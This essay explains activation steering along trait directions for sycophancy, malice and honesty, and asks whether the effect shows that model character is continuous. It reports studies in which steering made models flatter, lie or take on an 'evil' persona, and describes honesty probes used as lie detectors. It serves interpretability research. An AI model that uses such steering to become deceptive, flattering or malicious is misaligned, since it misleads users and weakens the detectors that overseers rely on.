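# Steering language models along trait directions, and whether it shows that their character is continuous

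## What is a trait direction, and what does it mean to steer along one?

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour while the model runs, without retraining it or rewording the prompt. The operator adds a fixed list of numbers, called a trait direction, to the model's internal state at each step of writing. One such list makes the model flatter its users, another makes it give malicious advice, and a third makes it more honest. Researchers can add a small or large multiple of the list, and a larger multiple often has a stronger effect.

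If stronger steering reliably produces more flattery, a model's character may itself be a matter of degree, with slightly and very sycophantic models on the same scale and others in between. But character could be arranged differently and still produce the same gradual result. Comparing these possibilities requires some knowledge of how a model produces text and what the added numbers do inside it.

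### From tokens to activations

A language model predicts the next token of a text, which is a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of "So long and thanks for", after which a model might assign a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and less to "your" and "that". To write a reply, the system draws one token according to the predicted probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again. Because each draw is random, the same model can answer the same question differently at different times.

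A neural network computes the probabilities from the text. In nearly all current models, it is a type called the transformer. It first replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers. A series of layers then revises that vector; GPT-3, a large model from 2020, had 96 layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the vector being revised the residual stream. Each layer computes a result from the residual stream and adds it back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's original vector and the results from earlier layers. It has hundreds of dimensions (entries in the list) in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

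*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the work of one layer in simplified form:

r_next = r + Attention(r) + MLP(r)

Here r is the residual stream. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part transforms each token's vector separately. The equation leaves out some details of real models, including a rescaling step called layer normalization. Each token has its own residual stream vector, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes, and after the last layer a final operation turns that vector into probabilities for the next token. Below, "activation" means the vector that the model computes at a given layer for a given token.

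Layers communicate by adding vectors to the residual stream, and a person can do the same. If someone adds a vector at layer 15, the layers above receive only the sum, with no separate record of where its parts came from. Elhage and colleagues point out that added information stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it.

### Directions, projections and the steering formula

A vector of two numbers can be drawn as an arrow on paper. Its direction is the way it points, whatever its length, and a unit vector is an arrow of length 1. We find how far an activation lies along a direction by multiplying the activation and the unit vector in that direction entry by entry, then adding the products. This sum is called the dot product, and here it is the activation's projection on the direction. The same definitions and arithmetic apply to vectors with ten thousand entries.

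A trait direction is a vector in activation space along which a model's expression of some trait rises or falls. Researchers usually obtain one by averaging the activations from responses that show the trait and subtracting the average from responses that lack it. Steering then consists of one line, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers train chat models, gives as

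h ← h + αv

where h is the activation at a chosen layer, v is the trait direction and α is the steering strength. The addition happens at every token that the model generates. A positive α strengthens the trait, and a negative one suppresses it.

In a toy model whose activations have only two entries, the activation at some token might be h = (3, 1) and the sycophancy direction v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The projection of h onto v is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Steering at strength 2 gives (3, 1) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 2.6), whose projection is 4.6. Strength 5 gives (6, 5), with a projection of 7.6.

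| Steering strength | Activation | Projection on v | Part at right angles to v | Projection after rescaling to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 1) | 2.6 | 1.8 | 0.82 |
| 2 | (4.2, 2.6) | 4.6 | 1.8 | 0.93 |
| 5 | (6, 5) | 7.6 | 1.8 | 0.97 |

The projection rises by exactly the steering strength, while the part of the activation at right angles to v does not change. Both results follow from arithmetic alone and would hold for a randomly chosen direction, so they tell us nothing about sycophancy. The last column shows a simple form of layer normalization, in which each activation is divided by its length before it reaches the next layer. Even in this toy example, equal increases in strength then produce smaller and smaller changes in the next layer's input, and the part at right angles to v becomes a smaller share of the whole.

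So the formula guarantees only that the vector moves evenly at the point of injection. The later layers apply non-linear functions to the shifted vector, so their output could change gradually, level off or jump. If behaviour does change smoothly, that is an empirical finding about those layers.

A strength of 2 in one paper has no fixed relation to a strength of 2 in another, because papers differ in whether they rescale v to unit length and in the layers and models they use. For example, if v is (6, 8) and a researcher leaves it at its original length, a strength of 0.5 produces the same shift, (3, 4), as a strength of 5 along the unit vector.

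### Three claims inside one hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis holds that neural networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. A trait like sycophancy might therefore correspond to a direction, though this is not obvious. The best-known early evidence for the hypothesis came from word vectors, where subtracting "queen" from "king" gives roughly the same vector as subtracting "woman" from "man". However, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one popular set of word vectors scored 75% on a test of such analogies and below 30% on a larger one.

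Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the term "linear representation hypothesis" covers several related claims that people often treat as one. Three of these claims matter for steering.

The first is that a concept can be read off linearly, meaning that some weighted sum of the activation's entries indicates whether the concept is present. Researchers test this by fitting the weights, which they call a linear probe, to labelled examples. A probe's success depends heavily on how they define the concept. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on moves from the board game Othello. Probes for black versus white pieces reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, whereas probes for "my piece" versus "your piece" reached 99%.

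Steering rests on a second claim, that adding a multiple of a concept's vector makes the concept more likely to appear in the output. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) expresses this as an inequality stating that the concept's probability is higher after the addition than before. The inequality requires only an increase, which could be steady or could start slowly and then become steep, so a trait can pass the test for linear steering even if its dose-response curve is far from linear.

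Then there is the claim that concepts add together. On this view an activation is a baseline plus a sum of concept directions, each with its own coefficient:

h = b + x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

A reply could then be sycophantic, formal and about gardening at once, with one term for each. But a model appears to store more concepts than it has dimensions. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) explains that it may therefore place them in directions that are only almost at right angles. Steering along one direction then also changes the projection on others. If two unit directions have a dot product of 0.1, steering at strength 5 along one raises the projection on the other by 0.5.

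Evidence for one of these claims does not necessarily support the others. A probe may find information that the later layers never use, so Lee and colleagues distinguish whether a model forms a linear representation from whether it uses one. Yao and colleagues also show mathematically that a probe and a steering vector are different kinds of object, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. If we measure the second entry in the toy model in units half as large, the activation (3, 1) becomes (3, 2). The steering vector changes in the same way, from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.6, 1.6), but the probe must change in the opposite way, to (0.6, 0.4), to still give 2.6. The same two numbers could serve as both probe and steering vector only because of the units we started with. Researchers therefore need separate experiments to learn where activations lie along a direction and what happens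 when someone pushes them along it.

The hypothesis does not always hold. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels and colleagues, 2025) shows that models represent the days of the week as a circle, which no single direction can capture. Lee and colleagues conclude in their survey that it only makes sense to ask whether the hypothesis holds for a particular concept, in a particular model, at a particular layer, on particular data. The evidence for the kinds of traits discussed here is fairly encouraging. *Context Matters* (Agarwal, Navani and Barez, 2025), which the survey cites, examined sycophancy, truthfulness, refusal, persuasion, pessimism and hallucination (the invention of false facts), and found that both probing and steering worked best at layer 15 of a 28-layer model. However, the main theoretical results apply only to the final layer, so we still lack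 a good explanation of why steering regularly works in the middle of the network.

### Base models, post-training and the Assistant

Before asking whether a model's character is continuous, we need to know whose character we mean. Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. The result is a base model, which continues documents and has no settled habit of answering anyone. Lambert gave the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B Base, an open model from Meta. It completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order, a convention on plant varieties and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through further training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

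Developers call that further training post-training. Jurafsky and Martin divide it into instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of requests and good responses; preference alignment, in which it learns to produce the response that human or machine judges chose over another; and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A persona is a character with coherent traits that a model can enact. Through post-training, developers train a chat model to enact a default persona, the Assistant, which is courteous and inclined to help users.

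Developers now shape this persona on purpose. Lambert describes how Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, added "character training" to Claude 3 to instil traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. He also reports that researchers trained copies of a small Llama model to have narrower personalities, then asked each where to buy steroids. The sarcastic, caring and poetic copies all declined, each in its own manner. Training can evidently change a model's manner a lot without changing whether it refuses a request.

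A chat model responds as the Assistant by default, so when researchers steer it under ordinary prompts, a steering strength of zero gives the Assistant as its developers left it. Users can bring out a different voice with a prompt alone, for example by asking the model to write an email in the role of a burnt-out employee.

### What a rising sycophancy curve could mean

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy. Suppose a researcher has a direction for it and gives a chat model a hundred prompts in which the user defends a mistaken belief or shows off a mediocre poem. The researcher collects replies at five increasing steering strengths, and a second language model rates each reply for sycophancy from 0 to 100. The average scores are 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Plotted against steering strength, they form a dose-response curve, which in this case is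 a rising straight line. These figures are invented and tidier than real data, but Lambert describes a similar pattern in steered replies, which run from mild agreeableness to absurd flattery.

The effect of steering a model toward sycophancy can be interpreted in three ways. On the graded-character reading, steering moves the model through a series of intermediate characters, each a little more sycophantic than the last. On the persona-switching reading, the model has several fixed personas, and steering changes the probability that each one produces the reply. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) develops a similar account. On the expression reading, the model keeps a single persona, and steering changes only how strongly that persona shows its sycophancy.

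## How are directions for sycophancy, malice and honesty found?

Methods for finding a trait direction compare a model's activations on text that shows the trait with its activations on text that lacks it. They differ in how they produce the two sets of text and at which tokens they record activations. These choices matter because the comparison captures every difference between the sets, and the trait may be only one of them.

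### Subtracting one average from another

Most trait directions are a difference of means. Lambert gives the formula, for a chosen layer, as

v = (1/|S⁺|) Σ a⁺ − (1/|S⁻|) Σ a⁻

S⁺ is the set of responses that show the trait, |S⁺| is the number of them, and a⁺ is the activation for one of them. S⁻ is the set of responses that lack the trait, and a⁻ is the activation for one of those.

Suppose two sycophantic responses have activations (5, 2) and (7, 4), and two frank responses have (1, 4) and (3, 2). The averages are (6, 3) and (2, 3), so their difference, v, is (4, 0). The second entry varies between responses, perhaps with the topic, but its average is the same in both sets, so it cancels. If all the sycophantic responses were also longer than the frank ones, length would not cancel, and v would be partly a direction for length.

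A researcher can also fit a linear probe that separates the two sets and use its weights as the direction. A probe and a steering vector are mathematically different kinds of object, but they can be nearly the same in practice. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) fitted probes for honesty and compassion in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, and both closely matched the difference of means at every layer.

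### Telling a model to be honest or dishonest

Zou, Phan and colleagues, in *Representation Engineering* (2023), looked for an honesty direction by running a model on the same true statements under two instructions, one to be honest and one to be dishonest. They recorded the activation at every token of the response. The response was identical in both runs, so any difference in the activations had to come from the instruction.

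They then subtracted one set of activations from the other in each pair and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. PCA normally begins by subtracting the average of the vectors, which here would remove what all the pairs have in common. The researchers avoided this by reversing the sign of every second difference. Between 5 and 128 examples were usually enough.

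The resulting direction distinguished honest from dishonest instructions on new examples with over 90% accuracy. The researchers could also steer with it. When they subtracted it, a model that normally named Mount Everest as the highest mountain said the highest mountain was in the United States, and when they added it, a model instructed to lie gave the correct answer.

The effect was smaller on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. Adding a direction of this kind raised the accuracy of Llama 2 13B Chat from 35.9% to 42.4%. Recomputing the vector for each question, from a truthful and an untruthful prompt, raised accuracy to 54.0%, so a fixed direction evidently captured only part of what the instruction changed.

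### Comparing answer letters

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, replaced the instruction with a multiple-choice question. Of its two answers, A and B, one showed the behaviour and the other showed its opposite. They appended each letter in turn, recorded the activation at that letter, and averaged the difference between the two activations over hundreds of questions. The two versions of a question differed by a single token, so nearly everything else cancelled in the subtraction.

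The answer letters also affect the activations, which always formed one cluster for A and another for B. This difference cancels in the average only if the sycophantic answer is A about as often as B. Clusters that corresponded to the behaviour appeared about a third of the way through the layers, often suddenly. For refusal, they were visible at layer 10 of Llama 2 7B Chat but not at layer 9.

Steering at layer 13 changed most of the behaviours on new multiple-choice questions. The probability that the 13B model chose to accept changes from its developers was 0.45 with the vector subtracted, 0.57 without steering and 0.83 with the vector added. Adding the sycophancy vector did not raise the probability of the sycophantic answer, and the corresponding figures were 0.56, 0.63 and 0.60. In free text, however, GPT-4's ratings of the 7B model's sycophancy on a ten-point scale rose from 0.26 with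 the vector subtracted to 0.58 without steering and 1.26 with it added. These ratings are still very low, but a direction built from single answer letters did affect whole replies. At a multiplier of 2, the 7B model called a diet of nothing but dessert a great idea, and at −2 it warned about the sugar.

### From a written description to a persona vector

Both of these methods require someone to design a contrast for each trait. Chen and colleagues automated that work in 2025 with the persona-vector method, which starts from a description such as "sycophancy: excessive agreeableness and flattery". As Lambert and Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, describe it, the method runs as follows:

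1. A strong language model reads the description and writes pairs of system prompts, which are instructions placed before a conversation. One prompt in each pair elicits the trait and the other suppresses it.
2. The target model answers questions under both prompts. For the trait "evil", one question in Zeng and colleagues' set asks what to do after finding a neighbour's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside.
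3. A judge, which is another language model, rates responses for the trait from 0 to 100.
4. The researcher averages the activations over all the tokens of each response, then subtracts the mean of the trait-suppressing responses from the mean of the trait-exhibiting ones. This gives one vector per layer.
5. The researcher steers with each vector and keeps the layer that has the strongest effect.

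According to Zeng and colleagues, Chen and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and checked its ratings against human ratings. Zeng and colleagues used a smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, as their judge and compared it with GPT-4.1-mini on evil, hallucination and sycophancy. The two judges produced similar curves.

The method works only if the model produces responses that show the trait. When Zeng and colleagues tried to extract an "evil" vector from gpt-oss-20b, the model refused to answer whenever the word "evil" appeared in the system prompt, so they had no positive responses to average. A vector extracted from a fine-tuned copy still produced the trait in the original model, so a failed extraction does not show that a model lacks the direction.

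### What else differs between the two sets

Researchers usually find a sycophancy direction by contrasting answers that endorse a user's mistaken belief with answers that correct it. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) does this with 100 questions. Every sycophantic answer in such a set is false and every frank answer is true, so the direction may partly represent falsehood. It may also represent agreement in general, because the set has no cases where the user is right. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) uses honest completions as the non-sycophantic side and describes negative steering as promoting honesty, so its sycophancy direction could be much the same as an honesty direction with the sign reversed. Panickssery and colleagues found a small sign of this overlap when subtracting their own sycophancy vector slightly improved scores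 on TruthfulQA.

The direction for malice comes from comparing responses to prompts that ask for an evil character with responses to prompts that forbid one. The two sets probably differ in tone, theatricality and willingness to help with harmful requests, as well as in ill will. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, report that Chen and colleagues broke the "evil" vector down with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few narrow features from a large learned set. The components included features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. These do not have to go together, since a manipulator may be polite and many people who spread conspiracy theories mean no harm. The vector combines them in whatever proportions they occurred in the responses used to extract it.

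**Honesty.** Zou and colleagues distinguish a truthful model, which avoids false statements, from an honest one, which asserts what it believes. A model that sincerely repeats a misconception is honest but not truthful. They find the direction by contrasting instructions to be honest with instructions to be dishonest, so it might represent the instruction, or the answer the instruction requires, rather than honesty. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) provides some evidence for this, since a linear probe could read from the middle layers whether the model's instructed output was "True" or "False". *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) notes that probes in earlier work on strategic deception may similarly have learned to recognise text about deception instead of deception itself.

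Herbster and colleagues used more closely matched prompts. In each of 50 scenarios, a system prompt gave the model a role and a mistake it had made, such as missing a security flaw while reviewing code, and the affected user then asked about the mistake. The honest and dishonest prompts differed only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. This controls for topic and role, but the direction could still represent admitting fault rather than honesty more broadly. That narrower interpretation is less likely because steering along the direction also raised scores on MASK, a standard honesty benchmark, and reduced deception in the social game *Among Us*.

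### One direction or several for each trait?

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, tested whether sycophancy has a single direction by separating behaviours that the usual contrast mixes. In their prompts, a user claimed, for example, that 18 − 12 is 5, or that it is 6. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, so that they would not count agreement out of ignorance as sycophancy. Agreeing with 5 then counted as sycophantic agreement, and agreeing with 6 as genuine agreement. They also added extravagant praise of the user to some responses, whether or not the user was right. They then computed a difference of means for each of the three behaviours.

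They compared the directions by cosine similarity, the dot product of two unit vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In layers 2 to 10 of Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25 and rose somewhat from layer 30. The praise direction's similarity to each of the other two stayed below 0.2 throughout. Adding any one of the directions mostly changed the matching behaviour and had little effect on the other two. Models from other families showed the same pattern.

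The separation of praise from agreement is convincing, because the experiment varied them independently and steering could then change each independently. The split between sycophantic and genuine agreement is harder to interpret. They differ only in whether the user's claim is true, so the later layers may just be combining a representation of agreement with one of truth. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty and deception.

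Other proposals divide sycophancy differently. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) describes a scheme that classifies it by whether the model flatters a user's position or the user as a person, and whether it does so openly or by implication. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) suggests building sycophancy from personality directions, for example by adding flexibility to sentimentality and subtracting inquisitiveness. This is a hypothesis, not an experimental result.

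If a single score covers several behaviours, a rising curve is harder to interpret. A judge could give 50 out of 100 both to a reply that is full of compliments but factually correct and to a plain reply that endorses a false claim. The average sycophancy score could then rise smoothly while the model moved from one kind of reply to the other.

Zou and colleagues extracted truthfulness directions from three sources and used each to choose among the answers on TruthfulQA. With Llama 2 70B Chat, they chose the correct answer 65.9% to 69.8% of the time, compared with 29.9% when they took the answer the model rated most probable. They concluded that models have a consistent internal concept of truth, but different directions can be equally accurate.

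*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reviews evidence that truth directions do not always generalize. Probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones, and in one study truth directions from different tasks were nearly at right angles to each other. One explanation for the failure on negated statements is that models use two directions, which *Can LLMs Lie?* describes as a general truth direction and one that is sensitive to whether a sentence affirms or denies something.

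A probe direction found using only affirmative statements can fail on negated ones. Suppose the first entry of an activation is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the second entry matches the first for affirmative statements but has the opposite sign for negated ones. True and false affirmative statements are then at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so their difference of means points along (1, 1). A true negated statement such as "Paris is not in Spain" is at (1, −1), and a false one is at (−1, 1). Both project to zero on (1, 1), so the direction that separates true from false affirmative statements perfectly cannot do so for negated statements.

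*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* concludes that models contain truth directions of varying generality, from some that cover every domain to others that cover only one. It cites earlier work in which probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on unfamiliar data, while training on more than 40 datasets gave robust results. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) offers preliminary evidence that consistent truth directions emerge only in more capable models. Lying may also be more varied than falsehood, since *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports that lie detectors often fail when applied to a different type of lie. So "the honesty direction" usually means a direction that works for the kinds of honesty in the data used to find it.

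### Predicting a trait from a projection

Researchers can use a trait direction to read a model's activations as well as change them. Lambert explains that the projection of the last prompt token onto a persona vector predicts how strongly the response will show the trait. This projection is available before the model starts writing, so a developer could flag a malicious response in advance. Developers can also measure how far the responses in a training set differ from the model's own along a trait direction, to find examples that are likely to shift the model's character.

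Projections of individual tokens can be informative. Panickssery and colleagues found that "I cannot help" had a positive component along their refusal vector, while words describing the forbidden act had a negative one. Herbster and colleagues set a threshold on the projection and steered only the tokens that fell on the dishonest side. On average, this preserved the model's general abilities better than steering every token.

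Zou and colleagues built a lie detector by adding up projections on the honesty direction across 20 middle layers and reversing the sign. It flagged deliberate lies and hallucinations, which need not be intentional. It also responded when the model merely discussed the consequences of lying, so a high reading does not prove that the model lied.

In one of their tests, a student had thrown away the teacher's gradebook and had to report a grade of D−. The model truthfully answered D−, but only because the researchers always took the most probable token. It gave D a probability of 39.8%, C 37.3%, B 11.6% and A 11.3%, so sampling from these probabilities would have given a false grade about 60% of the time. When the researchers added that the student could not afford a bad grade, the model claimed a B+ and the detector's reading rose. A model's tendency to lie can therefore be a matter of degree,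 even though each grade it reports is either true or false.

A strong overall correlation between projections and trait-expression scores can also mislead. Suppose ten prompts request malice, each with a projection of 8 and a score of 90, and ten forbid it, each with a projection of 2 and a score of 5. The correlation is perfect, yet the responses show only two levels of malice. Projections would be better evidence about degrees of malice if they also predicted differences in score among prompts of the same kind.

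### Many vectors can have the same effect

Even for one narrowly defined trait, there may be no unique direction to find. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove a version of this claim. They begin with an approximation that holds for weak steering:

o ≈ o₀ + αJv

Here o is the list of logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities for the next token, and o₀ is the same list without steering. J, the Jacobian, is a table of how much each logit changes when each entry of the activation changes slightly. Now suppose that some vector v₀ has no effect on the logits, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then

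J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and steering with v + v₀ has the same effect as steering with v. Any multiple of v₀ would do as well, so infinitely many vectors are equivalent. For instance, take a single logit equal to the first entry of the activation plus twice the second, which makes J = (1, 2). Steering by (1, 1) raises the logit by 3. Steering by (2, −1) does nothing. Their sum, (3, 0), points in a different direction from (1, 1) and also raises the logit by 3.

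The proof depends on such ineffective vectors existing. A real model may have no exactly ineffective vectors, because it has tens of thousands of logits and only a few thousand entries in each activation. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that many vectors are nearly ineffective, because activations from 200 prompts varied appreciably along only about 60 of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B. But a change along a dimension where activations usually vary little could still affect the output, and they acknowledge that they have not proved a connection. The Jacobian also changes with the prompt, so a vector that has no effect on one prompt may affect the output on another.

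Their experiments test the practical version of the claim. They extracted vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness from two models, added random vectors at right angles to them, and steered on 100 new prompts. They measured the change in trait scores with Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. The average was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for a small Qwen model. Vectors from PCA and from a difference of means also had similar effects, with d below 0.27, although their cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32.

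These results support a weaker conclusion than the proof does. In a test across different kinds of prompts, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute to noisy classifiers. The logits also changed. For truthfulness in Qwen, steering moved them by a distance of 113, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by a further 118.

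Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing the steering vector with a random one moved the logits even more than adding a perpendicular vector did. In Qwen, the addition had 0.67 to 0.73 times the effect of the replacement, which is about the ratio expected from geometry alone. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to the original, so replacing one with the other moves the activation about √2 times as far as adding a perpendicular vector does. The expected ratio is therefore 1/√2, or about 0.71, even if the model ignores no direction. Llama's ratios, from 0.47 to 0.68, are better evidence that it is less sensitive to the added vectors.

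So different vectors can produce similar trait scores, even if they do not produce identical text. This matters for the graded-character reading because two vectors at the same strength lead to different activations. If their trait-score curves look alike, we cannot tell from the curves which set of intermediate activations, if either, corresponds to intermediate characters.

### Why extraction always produces a line

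A more basic limitation is that a difference of means gives a direction with a continuous scale even if the model's activations never fall between the two averages, because any two distinct points define a line.

Suppose eight responses differ only in the first entry of their activations. Four are frank and four are sycophantic.

| Arrangement | Frank responses | Sycophantic responses | Two means | Difference |
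|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1.5 and 5.5 | 4 |
| Two separate clusters | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 5, 5, 6, 6 | 1.5 and 5.5 | 4 |

In the first row, sycophancy increases by equal steps and the boundary between the two sets is arbitrary. In the second, there are two types of response with a gap between them. Both rows produce exactly the same vector, so it is impossible to tell from the vector alone which row it came from, and we could steer to the midpoint of 3.5 in either case. Similarly, we can measure positions to the metre along a line from the average location of a Londoner to that of a New Yorker, even though the line crosses the Atlantic, where hardly anyone lives.

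PCA and linear probes have the same problem, because they also return a direction for whatever data they receive. Zou and colleagues mention that the choice of method may depend on whether a concept is continuous or discrete, but a researcher has to find out separately which it is.

The second row resembles some real data. Herbster and colleagues plotted the projections of their honest and dishonest responses and found two clusters with a clear gap between them. They found the same for compassionate and dismissive responses. But they had prompted the model either to report truthfully or to deflect, and never to be moderately honest. The gap may therefore come from the prompts rather than the model, so it doesn't show that honesty is discrete.

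Most extraction data is divided into two contrasting sets, because the methods require it. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* lists its true-or-false labels as a limitation and recommends graded scales of truth for future work. *Can LLMs Lie?* rated responses from 1 for the truth to 10 for the best deceptive lie, which allows a response to fall in the middle. To find out whether the space between two clusters is empty, researchers would need to prompt models for intermediate degrees of a trait and see where the activations fall.

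## What would it mean for a model's character to be continuous or discrete?

Suppose researchers prompted a model for every degree of sycophancy and found activations all along the line between those for its frank and sycophantic responses. They still would not know whether the model has a moderately sycophantic character, because an activation can be intermediate when the character is not.

### Five things that can vary smoothly

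In a steering experiment, someone might describe any of these as continuous:

1. **The steering strength.** This is a number that the researcher chooses, so it is continuous by construction.
2. **The internal coordinate.** This is the activation's projection on the trait direction, which rises evenly with the strength.
3. **The average behaviour.** This is the mean trait-expression score that a dose-response curve plots.
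4. **The single response.** Responses vary continuously if one reply can show the trait to any intermediate degree.
5. **The character.** Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, count a character as a persona only if it is stable enough for us to recognise it again. Character is continuous if a model can enact such personas at every degree between two others.

The first three can be continuous when the last two are not. For example, a model might have exactly two characters, a frank one whose replies always score 10 for sycophancy and a flatterer whose replies always score 90. Steering would change only how often each one replies.

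| Steering strength | Projection | Replies scoring 10 | Replies scoring 90 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 3 | 75 | 25 | 30 |
| 2 | 4 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 | 75 | 70 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 100 | 90 |

The averages form a straight line, yet no reply scores 50 and the model has no moderately sycophantic character. Printers produce grey in the same way, with black and white dots too small to see. Adding black dots can darken the grey gradually, although each dot is either black or white.

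Single replies are therefore more informative than averages, but differences between replies don't always match differences in character. If a model would lie 61% of the time in Zou and colleagues' gradebook test, instead of about 60%, its character would be slightly different, but no single reply could reveal the difference. A model with a fixed character may also be blunt about a bad poem and effusive about a slightly better one, so its scores vary by degrees while its character stays the same. To measure a disposition, researchers need repeated replies to the same prompt as well as replies to many different prompts.

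### Three meanings of "discrete"

People who call personas discrete may mean that the model has a finite repertoire of characters. *Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models for Open-Domain Human-Machine Conversation* (2024) comes close to this view when it describes all possible characters as already present in the model after pretraining. In its account, each run picks among them more or less at random, and a role prompt makes suitable ones more likely. A finite repertoire matters only if it is fairly small. If a model had a thousand characters at evenly spaced degrees of sycophancy, a judge who scores replies from 0 to 100 could not distinguish them from a continuum.

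Character could also be discrete in the sense that there are gaps between possible characters, even if there are infinitely many of them. For example, frank characters might have any level of sycophancy from 0 to 20 and flatterers any level from 80 to 100, with no characters in between.

"Discrete" can also mean stable, in that the model returns to the same character after a small disturbance. The states that lead back to a character are its basin of attraction. Suppose a model's sycophancy can take any level from 0 to 10, and at each turn of a conversation it moves halfway towards whichever end is closer. If a user pushes the level to 4 and then stops, it falls to 2, 1 and then 0.5. If the user pushes it to 6, it rises to 8, 9 and then 9.5. Every level is possible, but only 0 and 10 are stable.

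When researchers steer a language model, they add the vector at every token, so the push is constant. In the same toy model, starting from 0, the level settles at 2 under a constant push of 1 per turn, and at 4 under a push of 2. A push of 3 carries the level past the midpoint, and it ends at 10. If character is stable in this way, behaviour should change gradually at low steering strengths and then jump. But if the jump comes at a different strength for each prompt, an average over many prompts may not show it. A more direct test would be to steer a model partway, stop, and see whether its behaviour returns to where it started.

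### What each reading predicts

The graded-character, persona-switching and expression readings agree about averages, at least roughly. They differ on what else should happen as the steering strength increases.

| | Graded-character reading | Persona-switching reading | Expression reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trait score | Rises as the character changes | Rises as one persona replies more often | Rises until the persona cannot show the trait more strongly |
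| Single responses to one prompt | Cluster around a level that moves with the strength | Stay at a few fixed levels, in changing proportions | Cluster around a level that moves with the strength |
| Other traits | May change gradually, each at its own rate | Change together, in the combinations that the personas have | Stay roughly the same |
| Stated identity | Changes gradually or, for small shifts, not at all | Matches whichever persona is replying | Stays the same |

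The prediction about other traits is quite precise if there are only two personas. Suppose one scores 10 for sycophancy, 40 for warmth and 90 for honesty, and the other scores 90, 80 and 30. If a quarter of the replies come from the second persona, the averages are 30, 50 and 75. Each average is a quarter of the way from the first persona's score to the second's. If average sycophancy were 30 and average warmth were 70, no mixture of these two personas could produce those averages.

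With enough personas, the persona-switching reading can fit almost any set of averages, so it is testable only if its supporters specify how many personas there are and what they are like. They should also expect traits to appear together within single replies. In this example, the sycophantic replies at a medium steering strength should also be the warm and dishonest ones.

What a model says it is provides weaker evidence. Developers train chat models to call themselves AI assistants, and a steered model might keep saying this even after much else about it had changed. An unchanged answer to "who are you?" therefore supports the expression reading only slightly, and less than a changed answer would count against it.

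The graded-character and expression readings are the hardest to separate, since both predict intermediate replies. They differ on whether steering changes the model's dispositions or only how it displays them. The essay *selection pressures on lm personas* draws a similar distinction for ordinary sycophancy. When a model agrees with a user's opinion, it may be enacting a character who is playing along, or one who really holds that opinion, because the user would probably be talking to someone like that. The essay treats the second explanation as more important. One way to tell the two apart under steering would be to ask the same question when the user has expressed no opinion. If the steered model still gives the false answer, it is doing more than playing along.

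### Role play without a fixed role

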